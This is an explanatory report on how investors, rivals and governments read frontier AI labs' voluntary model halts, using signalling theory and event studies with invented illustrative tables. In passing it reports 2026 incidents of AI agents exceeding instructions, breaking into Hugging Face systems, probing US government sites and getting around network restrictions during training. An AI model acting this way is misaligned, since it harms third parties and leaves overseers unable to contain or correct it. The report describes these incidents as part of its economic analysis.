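# How markets and rivals interpret a frontier AI lab voluntarily halting a model

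## What does it mean for an AI lab to halt a model voluntarily?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A voluntary halt is a lab's decision to stop, delay or withhold a model's training, internal use or release for stated safety reasons, without a government or court order. One well-known case dates from 2019. Such decisions became common in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together made at least six between April and November.

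Outsiders can see that a lab has halted a model, but not why. The lab may be acting out of caution or seeking publicity. It may also have found a fault it would rather not describe, or built a model that performs worse than it had hoped. The public faces much the same puzzle when carmakers recall cars or drug companies withdraw medicines, and economists have studied those cases for decades. Their main tools are signalling theory, which describes when an action reveals what the person taking it privately knows, and event studies, which estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's market value. Both can help with AI labs, but only once it is clear what a lab has stopped, because journalists and labs have used the word "pause" for very different things.

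### The stages at which a lab can stop

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text using a very large collection of documents. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing well. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other software, so a model in RL can already affect the outside world if the lab fails to seal off the environment, or "sandbox", in which it works. Staff also test the model and use it inside the company, sometimes to help build its successor, before the lab releases it to customers.

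A lab can halt a model before pretraining begins. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, reproduces the passage from Amodei's essay.

Stopping during training is more disruptive, since the lab has already committed computers and staff to a half-finished model. In August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had suspended RL training on its newest models for two weeks.

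A lab that keeps a finished model off the market can still use it internally to write code and run experiments, which is easy to overlook because customers never see it. OpenAI's September halt covered both training and internal use, and the company restarted them together, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has since adopted a standing rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

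A lab can also finish a model and then decline to release it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

The last option is to withdraw a model that customers already use, much like a car recall or a drug withdrawal. This is the one option that OpenAI and Anthropic did not take in their training pauses of 2026, when their existing products stayed on sale. Applying evidence from recalls to these pauses therefore requires some care. A carmaker that recalls a car admits a fault in something people own and has to pay for repairs, whereas a lab that postpones a training run has sold nothing faulty and owes nobody a refund. A closer comparison is a drug company that suspends a trial or delays a launch.

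### Voluntary halts, ordered halts and ordinary delays

When OpenAI stopped training in September, the US government was very unlikely to order a halt. President Donald Trump told reporters that same week that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Amodei has proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Under such a law, outsiders would learn much less about a lab from a halt, because careless and careful companies alike would have to stop at the threshold.

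A lab can halt a model voluntarily and still be under pressure to do so. Condon described labs under pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down. One day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. A lab can also put itself under an obligation. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are, to pause development of any model that reached the "Critical" level (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level for hacking. Its pause was still voluntary in the sense used here, since OpenAI wrote the policy and can rewrite it (and said in the same announcement that it would). But the company was less free to carry on quietly than a lab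 that had made no such promise.

It also matters whether a halt follows an incident. Three of the 2026 halts came after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions. Amodei insisted that no such incident prompted Anthropic's November delay and that the company "undertook it proactively". Researchers who study product recalls make the same distinction between companies that act before they have to and those that act after the damage.

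Labs also stop things for reasons unrelated to safety. In September OpenAI closed its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscription to new customers because heavy use of its Astra model had left it short of computing power. It was considering a safety pause in the same days, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) treated the two as a "double-pause", though only the safety pause fits the definition. From outside, a lab that postpones a training run because it lacks computing power looks just like one that does so to improve its safeguards, and a lab short of computing power has an obvious reason to say it is pausing for safety.

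Weak performance is even harder to separate from safety as a reason for halting a model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. A model that does things its user never authorised is both a safety problem and a poor product. Jain's statement would be true whether OpenAI held the model back for one of these reasons or both.

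### The main cases

The table sets out seven halts. Where a lab disclosed a halt only after it had begun, the date is that of the disclosure.

| Date | Lab and model | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Release of the full model | Release of smaller versions | Risk of misuse, such as fake news and spam | OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 |
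| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Use by selected organisations to secure their software | A leap in hacking ability | Anthropic released a model of the same class, with extra safeguards, in June |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, newest models | RL for two weeks; the largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training, other research, customer products | Time to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security | RL resumed after two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August |
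| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, pre-release models | Outside hacking tests; higher-risk RL environments | Other RL | Time to add real-time monitoring and harden sandboxes | Most RL resumed after several weeks; some environments stayed shut |
| 25 September 2026 | OpenAI, newest models | Training, evaluation and use with tools | ChatGPT and the public programming interface | Need for additional safeguards after further incidents | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
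| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Sale of existing models | Unauthorised behaviour in a more persistent model | OpenAI held the model back; a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by November |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic, next frontier model | Start of pretraining, for at least six weeks | Sale of existing models | A higher standard of security and alignment | Start planned for January, with a possible extension |

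OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept a finished model from the public for a while, then released it or a similar one. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. It published a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), because people might use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full model in November, when it wrote that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It limited access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software, as Epoch AI recounted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic put Claude Fable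 5, a model of the same class, on general sale.

Forlini reported that OpenAI's August halt was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Right after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then resumed each kind of work separately. Its two-week stop in RL applied only to the "latest models intended for deployment". By 18 August, when OpenAI published its account, that stop had ended, but the largest planned RL run was still on hold and a "significant number" of other workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. Condon later wrote that OpenAI had "halted development of its models" in July, a broader halt than any the company described.

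OpenAI said it stopped because of the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both accounts can be true if the incident made already planned work more urgent, but they leave outsiders unsure how much of the pause was foresight. The model's delay was short, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

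Anthropic's partial pause also came to light after most of it had ended. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had suspended outside hacking tests of pre-release models following three incidents it had disclosed in July. It had also briefly stopped its in-house tests and closed its riskier RL environments for several weeks. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and could return to their old jobs only when their new team had met set security criteria. Earlier in August, Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

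Sources differ on how long OpenAI's September pause lasted. The Chinese business daily 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), dated the triggering event to 20 September, when an agent in training found a way around its network restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. On 25 September the company announced the halt and said that it would not restart that training run, but would begin a new one with more work on alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dated the resumption to 1 October, "after 11 days of suspension", which would mean the pause began on the day of the incident. Condon placed the decision to stop on 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. If the longer figure is right, almost half of the pause had passed before the public knew of it. The public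 did not learn that the pause was over until 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a separate case, although OpenAI announced it during the September pause. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the model and attributed the decision to concerns the company's own researchers had raised. Since OpenAI moved on to a later version, the delay effectively cancelled that release.

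Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the seven that began before the model existed. It came eleven days after the company's shares started trading on the Nasdaq. Amodei said that the extra time would go mainly into securing the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and into alignment, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work such as alignment. Amodei did not present any of these measures as a step towards stopping altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for a slower pace and calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the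 technology first.

OpenAI published its own statement the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The statement did not announce a halt, but OpenAI said it had made the September pause "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To keep cautious labs from falling behind, Altman and Brockman proposed rules that would apply to every lab. In all seven halts in the table, the lab stopped unilaterally, without making its decision depend on what rivals did.

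### Delaying training and delaying release

Some press coverage of Anthropic's announcement confused delaying a release with delaying pretraining. Landymore first wrote that the company was "holding off releasing its next model", although there was no next model to release, and later wrote that it had delayed pretraining. The difference affects what a halt costs and what anyone can learn from it.

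A lab that withholds a finished model has already paid for the training, and it loses sales from the day it would have launched the model. It has also tested the model, so its decision may reveal something about the results. Outsiders can see that the model is not on sale, but they cannot tell whether the lab is still using it internally.

A delay before pretraining doesn't reduce revenue until months later, when the new model would have reached customers, and the lab may be able to limit that loss by speeding up later stages. The delay can't be a sign of a hidden defect in the model, because the model hasn't been built, but it could conceal other problems, such as a shortage of computers or weak security. Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Amodei gave the old and new starting dates only as months, and the public had never seen the original schedule. A pause during training falls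 between these cases. The lab has real work to interrupt and may well have seen something alarming in the model, but the only public evidence is usually the lab's own account, often published late.

### Who is watching, and what they want to know

Investors want to know what the decision means for future profits. A halt might show that managers are careful and so less likely to cause an expensive disaster, or it might be the first sign of a technical problem. The question became more pressing for Anthropic after the public bought $81 billion of its stock in the largest initial public offering on record.

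Rival labs want to know whether the lab that halted its model found a hazard they will soon face, and how much time they have gained. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models; a lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

Customers mostly need to know whether a halt affects the product they already use. The training pauses did not directly affect existing products, though Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features while their engineers worked on security. A business choosing a long-term supplier may also ask whether a company that keeps finding problems in its unreleased models has missed some in the models it sells.

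Governments have to judge whether companies will restrain themselves or must be made to by law. They can also be affected themselves. OpenAI's September announcement came hours after it disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites, and it had warned the agencies involved.

Safety researchers ask whether the risky work really stopped and whether the lab used the time to fix anything. They can answer these questions better than most people if the lab gives them access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed to review Anthropic's summer incidents independently. It had also examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, and in November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. That pace makes a six-week delay look smaller.

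Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

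## When does a costly safety action tell outsiders anything?

When rivals copy a responsible practice because it attracts recruits, more labs behave responsibly, but recruits can no longer use the practice to tell labs apart. Likewise, if only careful labs paused, outsiders could treat a pause as a sign of care, which would give careless labs a reason to pause too. Signalling theory is largely about when careless labs would lose more than they gain by doing so.

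### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who, before hiring, can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger applicants are worth 2. Education makes neither kind more productive, but y units of it cost a weaker applicant y in money and effort, and a stronger applicant only y/2.

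Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises any applicant's wage by 1. The weaker applicants won't get the education if y* is above 1, because it would cost them more than the raise. The stronger ones will get it if y* is below 2. At any level between 1 and 2, only the stronger applicants get the education, so the employer is right to treat it as a sign of a stronger applicant. Economists call it separation when different kinds of people act differently, so that others can tell them apart by their actions.

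The same applicants can also all act alike, which economists call pooling. Suppose half are weak and half are strong, and the employer assumes that anyone below y* is weak and that anyone who reaches it is worth the average, 1.5. If y* is below 0.5, every applicant gets the education, because skipping it would lose them more in wages than it saved, and the employer learns nothing about which applicants are strong.

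Spence concluded that an action can distinguish people who have a quality from those who lack it only if it costs less for those who have it. Such an action is called a costly signal, and it conveys information because it would cost too much for someone who lacked the quality. A high cost alone is not enough, because people who face the same costs and rewards will make the same choice. A signal also fails if the action is so useful in itself that everyone takes it. A pause may fail as a signal for this reason if the lab uses it for security work it badly needed anyway.

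AI labs differ from job applicants in ways that mostly make signalling harder. Spence's employer can see the education, whereas the public usually sees only an announcement that a pause has happened. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this as "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. The employer also eventually learns how good each worker is and can correct a mistaken belief, but when a lab pauses and no accident follows, nobody learns whether one would have happened without the pause.

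Frontier labs can build a reputation for honesty, whereas Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to do so. There are only a few of these labs, and they make announcements often, so a lab caught exaggerating would be less credible the next time.

### A worked example

Suppose that pausing costs a lab D = $4 billion in delay and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen with probability p and cost the lab L = $50 billion. Leaving reputation aside, the lab expects to gain pL − D by pausing. The table compares two labs that face different risks, then adds a reward for being thought careful, such as a higher share price or easier recruitment. All the figures are illustrative.

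| $ billion | Lab that sees p = 10% | Lab that sees p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accident cost avoided | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of delay | 4 | 4 |
| Net gain from pausing, with no reward | +1 | −3 |
| Net gain if looking careful is worth 2 | +3 | −1 |
| Net gain if looking careful is worth 4 | +5 | +1 |

With a reward of $2 billion, only the first lab pauses, so outsiders who see a pause can tell that the lab faces the higher risk. With a reward of $4 billion, both labs pause and outsiders learn nothing. The threshold is $3 billion, the amount the second lab loses by imitating the first. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states the general condition that the weaker sender must lose at least as much by imitating as it would gain in reputation. The paper studies people who use AI to produce the work on which others judge them. It shows that AI can support pooling, where weaker and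 stronger senders send the same signal, by changing how much a sender must give up to imitate. A lab can probably produce a polished safety report much more cheaply than it could a few years ago, but pausing a training run for six weeks still delays it by the full six weeks.

The pause in this example is as much evidence that the model is dangerous as that the lab is careful. The two labs might be equally careful but have built different models, in which case the lab that carried on has the safer one. A careless lab might also pause. Suppose a third lab ignores harm to other people and counts only $20 billion of the $50 billion as its own loss. It will not pause at a risk of 10%, since it expects to save only $2 billion. But at a risk of 25% it expects to save $5 billion, as much as the careful lab did at 10%, so it pauses too. Outsiders who see only the pause cannot tell a careful lab facing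 a 10% risk from a careless lab facing a 25% risk.

The example also shows that praise can be counterproductive. As investors, recruits and officials reward labs more for looking careful, more labs will pause without much to fear, and outsiders will learn less from a pause. Some of those pauses will also be wasteful, as when the second lab spends $4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion.

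Pauses would probably become less informative gradually, rather than all at once when the full reward reached $3 billion, because outsiders would reward a pause less once they noticed that lower-risk labs were pausing too. Suppose the two kinds of lab are equally common, and the reward is $4 billion multiplied by the probability outsiders assign to a pausing lab being higher-risk. If every lab paused, that probability would be 50% and the reward only $2 billion, too little for the lower-risk labs. If none of the lower-risk labs paused, the reward would be the full $4 billion and they would want to pause. In equilibrium, they pause one time in three. A pause then raises outsiders' belief that a lab is higher-risk from 50% to 75%, and the reward equals the $3 billion cost of imitation. On these assumptions, the full reward would have to reach $6 billion before a pause became completely uninformative.

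### Four readings of a halt

Real observers consider more than two explanations for a halt. They may think the lab was being cautious about a risk that other labs would have accepted. They may suspect a hidden defect, such as a model that ignores instructions or simply works badly. They may infer that the model is highly capable, since being very good at something can make a model too dangerous to release. Or they may think the lab is disguising a delay that was coming anyway, perhaps because it was short of computing power or behind schedule.

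Each reading has a plausible case from 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example of caution or of a defect, and Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious example of great capability. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) when it announced Mythos Preview. Company documents called the model the most capable Anthropic had ever developed. An investor who believes that will value the company more highly after the halt than before it, and a lab with an ordinary model would like investors to draw the same conclusion about its own model.

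A lab may halt a model for several reasons at once, but it helps to ask which was the main one. Observers can use Bayes' rule to update their answer as new evidence arrives. They multiply the probability they first gave each explanation by the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a lab withholds a finished model, then gives selected outside organisations access a week later. A lab with a remarkable model would have good reason to do this, but one with a broken or unfinished model would have little to show them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

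| Main reason for the halt | Belief before | Chance of outside access if true | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 30% | 20% | 6.0% | 40% |
| Hidden defect | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 10% |
| Great capability | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 40% |
| Cover for a delay | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 10% |

The observer's probability of great capability rises from 10% to 40%, while that of a hidden defect falls from 30% to 10%. Outside access is twelve times as probable under great capability as under a defect (60% against 5%), so the odds of great capability against a defect rise twelvefold, from 1:3 to 4:1. Access is weaker evidence for great capability over caution, and the observer now considers those two equally likely.

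The ratio also explains why the lab's own statement may tell outsiders so little. If labs would say "we stopped for safety reasons" 95% of the time under each of the four explanations, the statement shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about which one is true. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called such a signal neutral. Observers should therefore look for actions a lab would be unlikely to take if its stated reason were false, even if those actions are much less striking than the announcement.

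### Sinking costs and tying hands

States face a similar problem when they try to convince rivals that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs by paying upfront for an action such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard them make a public threat. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

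Tying hands is attractive because a sender that keeps its word avoids the penalty. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) compares sinking costs with tying hands, as "burning money" and "burning bridges", and finds that burning bridges can convey the same information without waste. For an AI lab, the delay caused by a pause is a sunk cost. To tie its hands, the lab could sign a contract that made it expensive to restart before an outside evaluator had approved its safeguards.

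Existing promises by AI labs are much weaker than that. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic loosened a safety pledge early in 2026, and the new version commits it only to matching competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several forms of AI governance, found that labs write their own commitments, choose the tests, interpret the results and revise the terms alone, with no forum where they have to justify their decisions. Dropping a promise may still embarrass a lab somewhat, but the lab has a ready excuse if a rival does the same.

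A pause that a lab announces in advance fits neither of Fearon's types very well, because most of the cost comes later and the lab will bear it even if nobody challenges the lab. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls these instalment costs. The sender may be able to stop paying them, however. When Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Anthropic had given up very little and could still have restarted early. Quek argues that instalments of this sort may need support from some form of tied hands.

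Quek's remaining type is the reducible cost, which the sender pays upfront but can recover by keeping its word. A state that builds bomb shelters spends the money immediately, but the shelters offset some of that cost by saving lives and property if the state goes to war as threatened. A lab could similarly deposit money with a third party that would return it only once the lab had met a security standard.

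Quek tested all four types in experiments and found that each made a sender more credible when the cost was high. When the cost was low, only reducible costs did better than signals that cost nothing. If investors respond the same way, a lab may gain no more credibility from a very short pause than from a press release. But Quek's subjects were judging international disputes, not companies. Politicians do seem to respond to costly signals much as the theory predicts. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands made a state look more resolved.

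Fearon's result that nobody bluffs is less certain. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens but also improves the chance of winning a war. In Slantchev's model, which combines the two effects, a state can sometimes bluff successfully. A pause is similar. A lab that spends the time on security gives up weeks of progress but comes out better protected, so it loses less by bluffing.

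*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. It classified public commitments to test models as tying hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It classified long-term verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, and investment in models that are easier to interpret as a reducible cost.

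One of the three case studies in CSET's paper covered private companies. It contrasted OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released something similar. CSET judged that Anthropic had made its safety commitments more credible by accepting a loss of future revenue, which CSET classed as an instalment cost. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

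The Claude example shows that Anthropic's delay was costly, but cost alone doesn't satisfy Spence's condition. A careless company would have lost the same revenue by waiting, so the delay was informative only if such a company would have valued its results less. Outsiders also had to believe that Claude was ready for release, since a company with an unfinished product would have waited too. CSET warned that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

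*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that Spence's condition can even be reversed. The paper examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that sunk costs would not convince them, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, and so will accept costs at least as large to seem harmless. Similarly, if the reward for looking careful is lighter regulation, a careless lab could benefit most, because strict rules would have forced it to change the most.

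Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A state may be sincere when it sends a signal, then get new leaders or want different things as it gains power. An AI lab can change its management too, and Anthropic now has public shareholders to answer to, so even a convincing pause in 2026 would be limited evidence of how it would behave in 2028. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because they give the sender a material reason to behave well later, but they note that there is little precedent for using them this way.

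### When outsiders read silence as bad news

A lab that halts a model also has to decide how much to disclose about it. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that sellers cannot gain by keeping quiet. For example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as they like, but may not lie. If the seller says "there are at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

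Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to avoid being taken for average. That lowers the average quality of the sellers still silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom reached the same result, whatever price the seller can charge, in a model of a salesman who can hide facts but cannot misreport them. He described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". Unlike Spence's signals, this mechanism does not require an expensive action. By the same reasoning, a lab that halts a model but refuses to publish its test results should expect outsiders to assume the worst results consistent with what it has said.

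The argument depends on several conditions that AI labs often fail to meet. One is that outsiders must know the lab has something to report. While Anthropic was keeping some of its RL environments shut in the summer, the public had no reason to find its silence suspicious.

Outsiders must also be able to check the lab's statements. In Grossman's example, buyers can count the apples when they open the box. A claim that a model "didn't quite meet the bar" is harder to check, particularly when the lab set the bar and ran the tests. Milgrom makes the stronger assumption that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which hardly anyone outside a lab could do.

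Disclosure also has to carry little risk. A lab that explains exactly how its model broke out of a sandbox may help attackers or rivals, so a responsible lab may have good reasons to say little. Once outsiders accept those reasons for silence, careless labs can give them too.

Even a lab that publishes a great deal can be selective. In a second version of the model, Milgrom assumed that the buyer could take in only a few of the available facts, and found that the salesman would report the most favourable ones. Few investors will read all of a 244-page system card, so a lab has considerable freedom over what goes in the summary.

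The theory also assumes that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on how they were doing, and senders predicted this fairly accurately. So a lab that withholds an embarrassing result may well avoid suspicion, especially among people who are new to the industry.

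Grossman proposed that buyers who cannot check quality directly look for a warranty. Buyers can't easily verify how well a car is built, but they can see when it breaks down, so a seller who will not guarantee against breakdowns probably has something to hide. An AI lab could make a similar offer by promising to compensate the victims of any accident. If an accident would do $50 billion of damage to other people, the promise would cost a lab with a 10% risk $5 billion on average, and a lab with a 2% risk $1 billion. Unlike a pause, the promise meets Spence's condition, because it costs less for the lab with the safer model. However, the lab would need to have the $50 billion or an insurer willing to provide it.

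## How can share prices show what investors make of an announcement?

Signalling theory describes what outsiders should conclude from a company's actions, while share prices offer evidence of what investors do conclude, since investors who misjudge a company lose money. But prices move for many reasons, so economists usually estimate the effect of an announcement with an event study, which compares a share's return (its percentage gain or loss) with the return it would probably have had without the news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traced the method back to a 1933 study of stock splits. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers reporting event studies in five leading journals between 1974 and 2000.

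### From daily returns to dollars

The analyst first finds the date on which investors learned the news, which may be later than the decision itself. Investors learned of OpenAI's August halt on 18 August, after the two-week stop in training had ended. The analyst then chooses an event window, typically the day of the announcement and at least one day on either side. The window includes the following day because companies often publish news after the stock market closes.

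The next step is to work out how the share normally behaves, using an earlier period such as the 120 trading days before the window. The most common tool is the market model:

R = a + b·Rm + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day, Rm is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500, and e is the part of the share's return that the index does not explain. The analyst chooses the values of a and b that fit the earlier period best. If b is 1.5, the share tends to rise by 1.5% when the index rises by 1%, and to fall by 1.5% when the index falls by 1%.

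The abnormal return on each day of the event window is the actual return minus the predicted one:

AR = R − (a + b·Rm)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.

Suppose an AI lab worth $400 billion announces a halt. Over the previous 120 trading days, a was 0.05%, b was 1.5, and the unexplained part of the daily return had a standard deviation of 2.5%. The table shows three invented days of trading.

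| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | −0.3% | −0.40% | −0.90% | −0.50% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.45% | −5.20% | −3.75% |
| Day after | +0.6% | +0.95% | +1.70% | +0.75% |
| Cumulative | | | | −3.50% |

A CAR of −3.5% on a $400 billion company is a loss of $14 billion. To judge whether that is unusual, the analyst compares it with the share's normal volatility. If abnormal returns on different days are independent, the standard error of their sum is the daily standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of days. With a daily standard deviation of 2.5% over three days, that is 2.5% × √3, or about 4.3%, which is $17 billion. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a loss of $48 billion to a gain of $20 billion. Because this interval includes zero, the analyst can't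 rule out that the announcement had no effect, even though the share fell by more than 5% that day.

Even this interval may be too narrow. Kothari and Warner warned that shares tend to be more volatile around important events than in the earlier period, so analysts who rely on the earlier volatility will find "significant" effects too often.

Event studies work much better when they average many events, because unrelated price movements tend to cancel out. MacKinlay examined 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. The 189 that beat forecasts by more than 2.5% produced an average abnormal return of 0.97% on the day, with a standard error of 0.10 percentage points. An effect of that size would be undetectable in almost any single announcement.

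### Why a price change does not measure belief

Even if the analyst knew that the halt had cost the lab exactly $14 billion, it would not follow that investors disbelieved the lab's explanation. The change in value combines several effects:

Change in value = − lost sales − revealed defect + avoided liability ± reputation ± expected regulation

Lost sales are the profits the lab gives up by delaying the model, including those from customers who switch to rivals. The revealed defect is the bad news about the technology that investors infer from the halt. Avoided liability is the accident costs the lab no longer expects to pay. Reputation covers changes in how customers, recruits and suppliers treat the lab. Regulation can raise or lower the share price, because a halt might persuade officials that the lab can restrain itself or that the technology needs stricter rules.

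The next table, again with invented figures, compares two groups of investors. The believers accept everything the lab has said. The cynics think the lab had nothing ready to release and is calling an ordinary delay a safety measure, but they expect customers and officials to be impressed.

| $ billion | Believers | Cynics |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | −15 | 0 |
| Revealed defect | −7 | 0 |
| Avoided liability | +5 | 0 |
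| Reputation | +2 | +2 |
| Expected regulation | +1 | +1 |
| Change in value | −14 | +3 |

The share price may fall if investors believe the lab and rise if they think the halt is a costless publicity exercise. But it could also rise if investors believe the lab, for example because they think the halt prevented a ruinous lawsuit. An analyst can therefore infer little about belief from the direction of the price change without estimating the separate parts. Investors also count only the costs that fall on the company. If a halt prevents $50 billion of harm to strangers whom the lab would never have had to compensate, investors who believe in that benefit still have no reason to pay more for the shares because of it.

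Economists have separated the parts in some other settings. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American companies facing enforcement actions for misrepresenting their finances. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out. The paper attributes 24.5% of that loss to investors correcting for the inflated accounts and 8.8% to expected legal penalties. It treats the remaining two-thirds as lost reputation, meaning investors expected the companies to get worse terms from customers, suppliers and lenders.

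The estimate of reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the other estimates, so it includes any errors in them. The method is harder to apply to an AI halt, which usually involves no fine or corrected accounts to subtract. An analyst would have to estimate lost sales and avoided accidents directly, and would probably know less about both than the lab does.

The size of the reputational loss also seems to depend on who was harmed. In a study of environmental violations summarised by the asset manager Mirova, companies lost 0.62% of their share value on average, while legal penalties averaged 2.26% of market value. The study found no statistically clear loss of reputation. The same researchers had found large reputational losses from fraud, where the victims are people who do business with the company. By that reasoning, investors might worry more about a model that deletes customers'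 files than about one that attacks a stranger's website.

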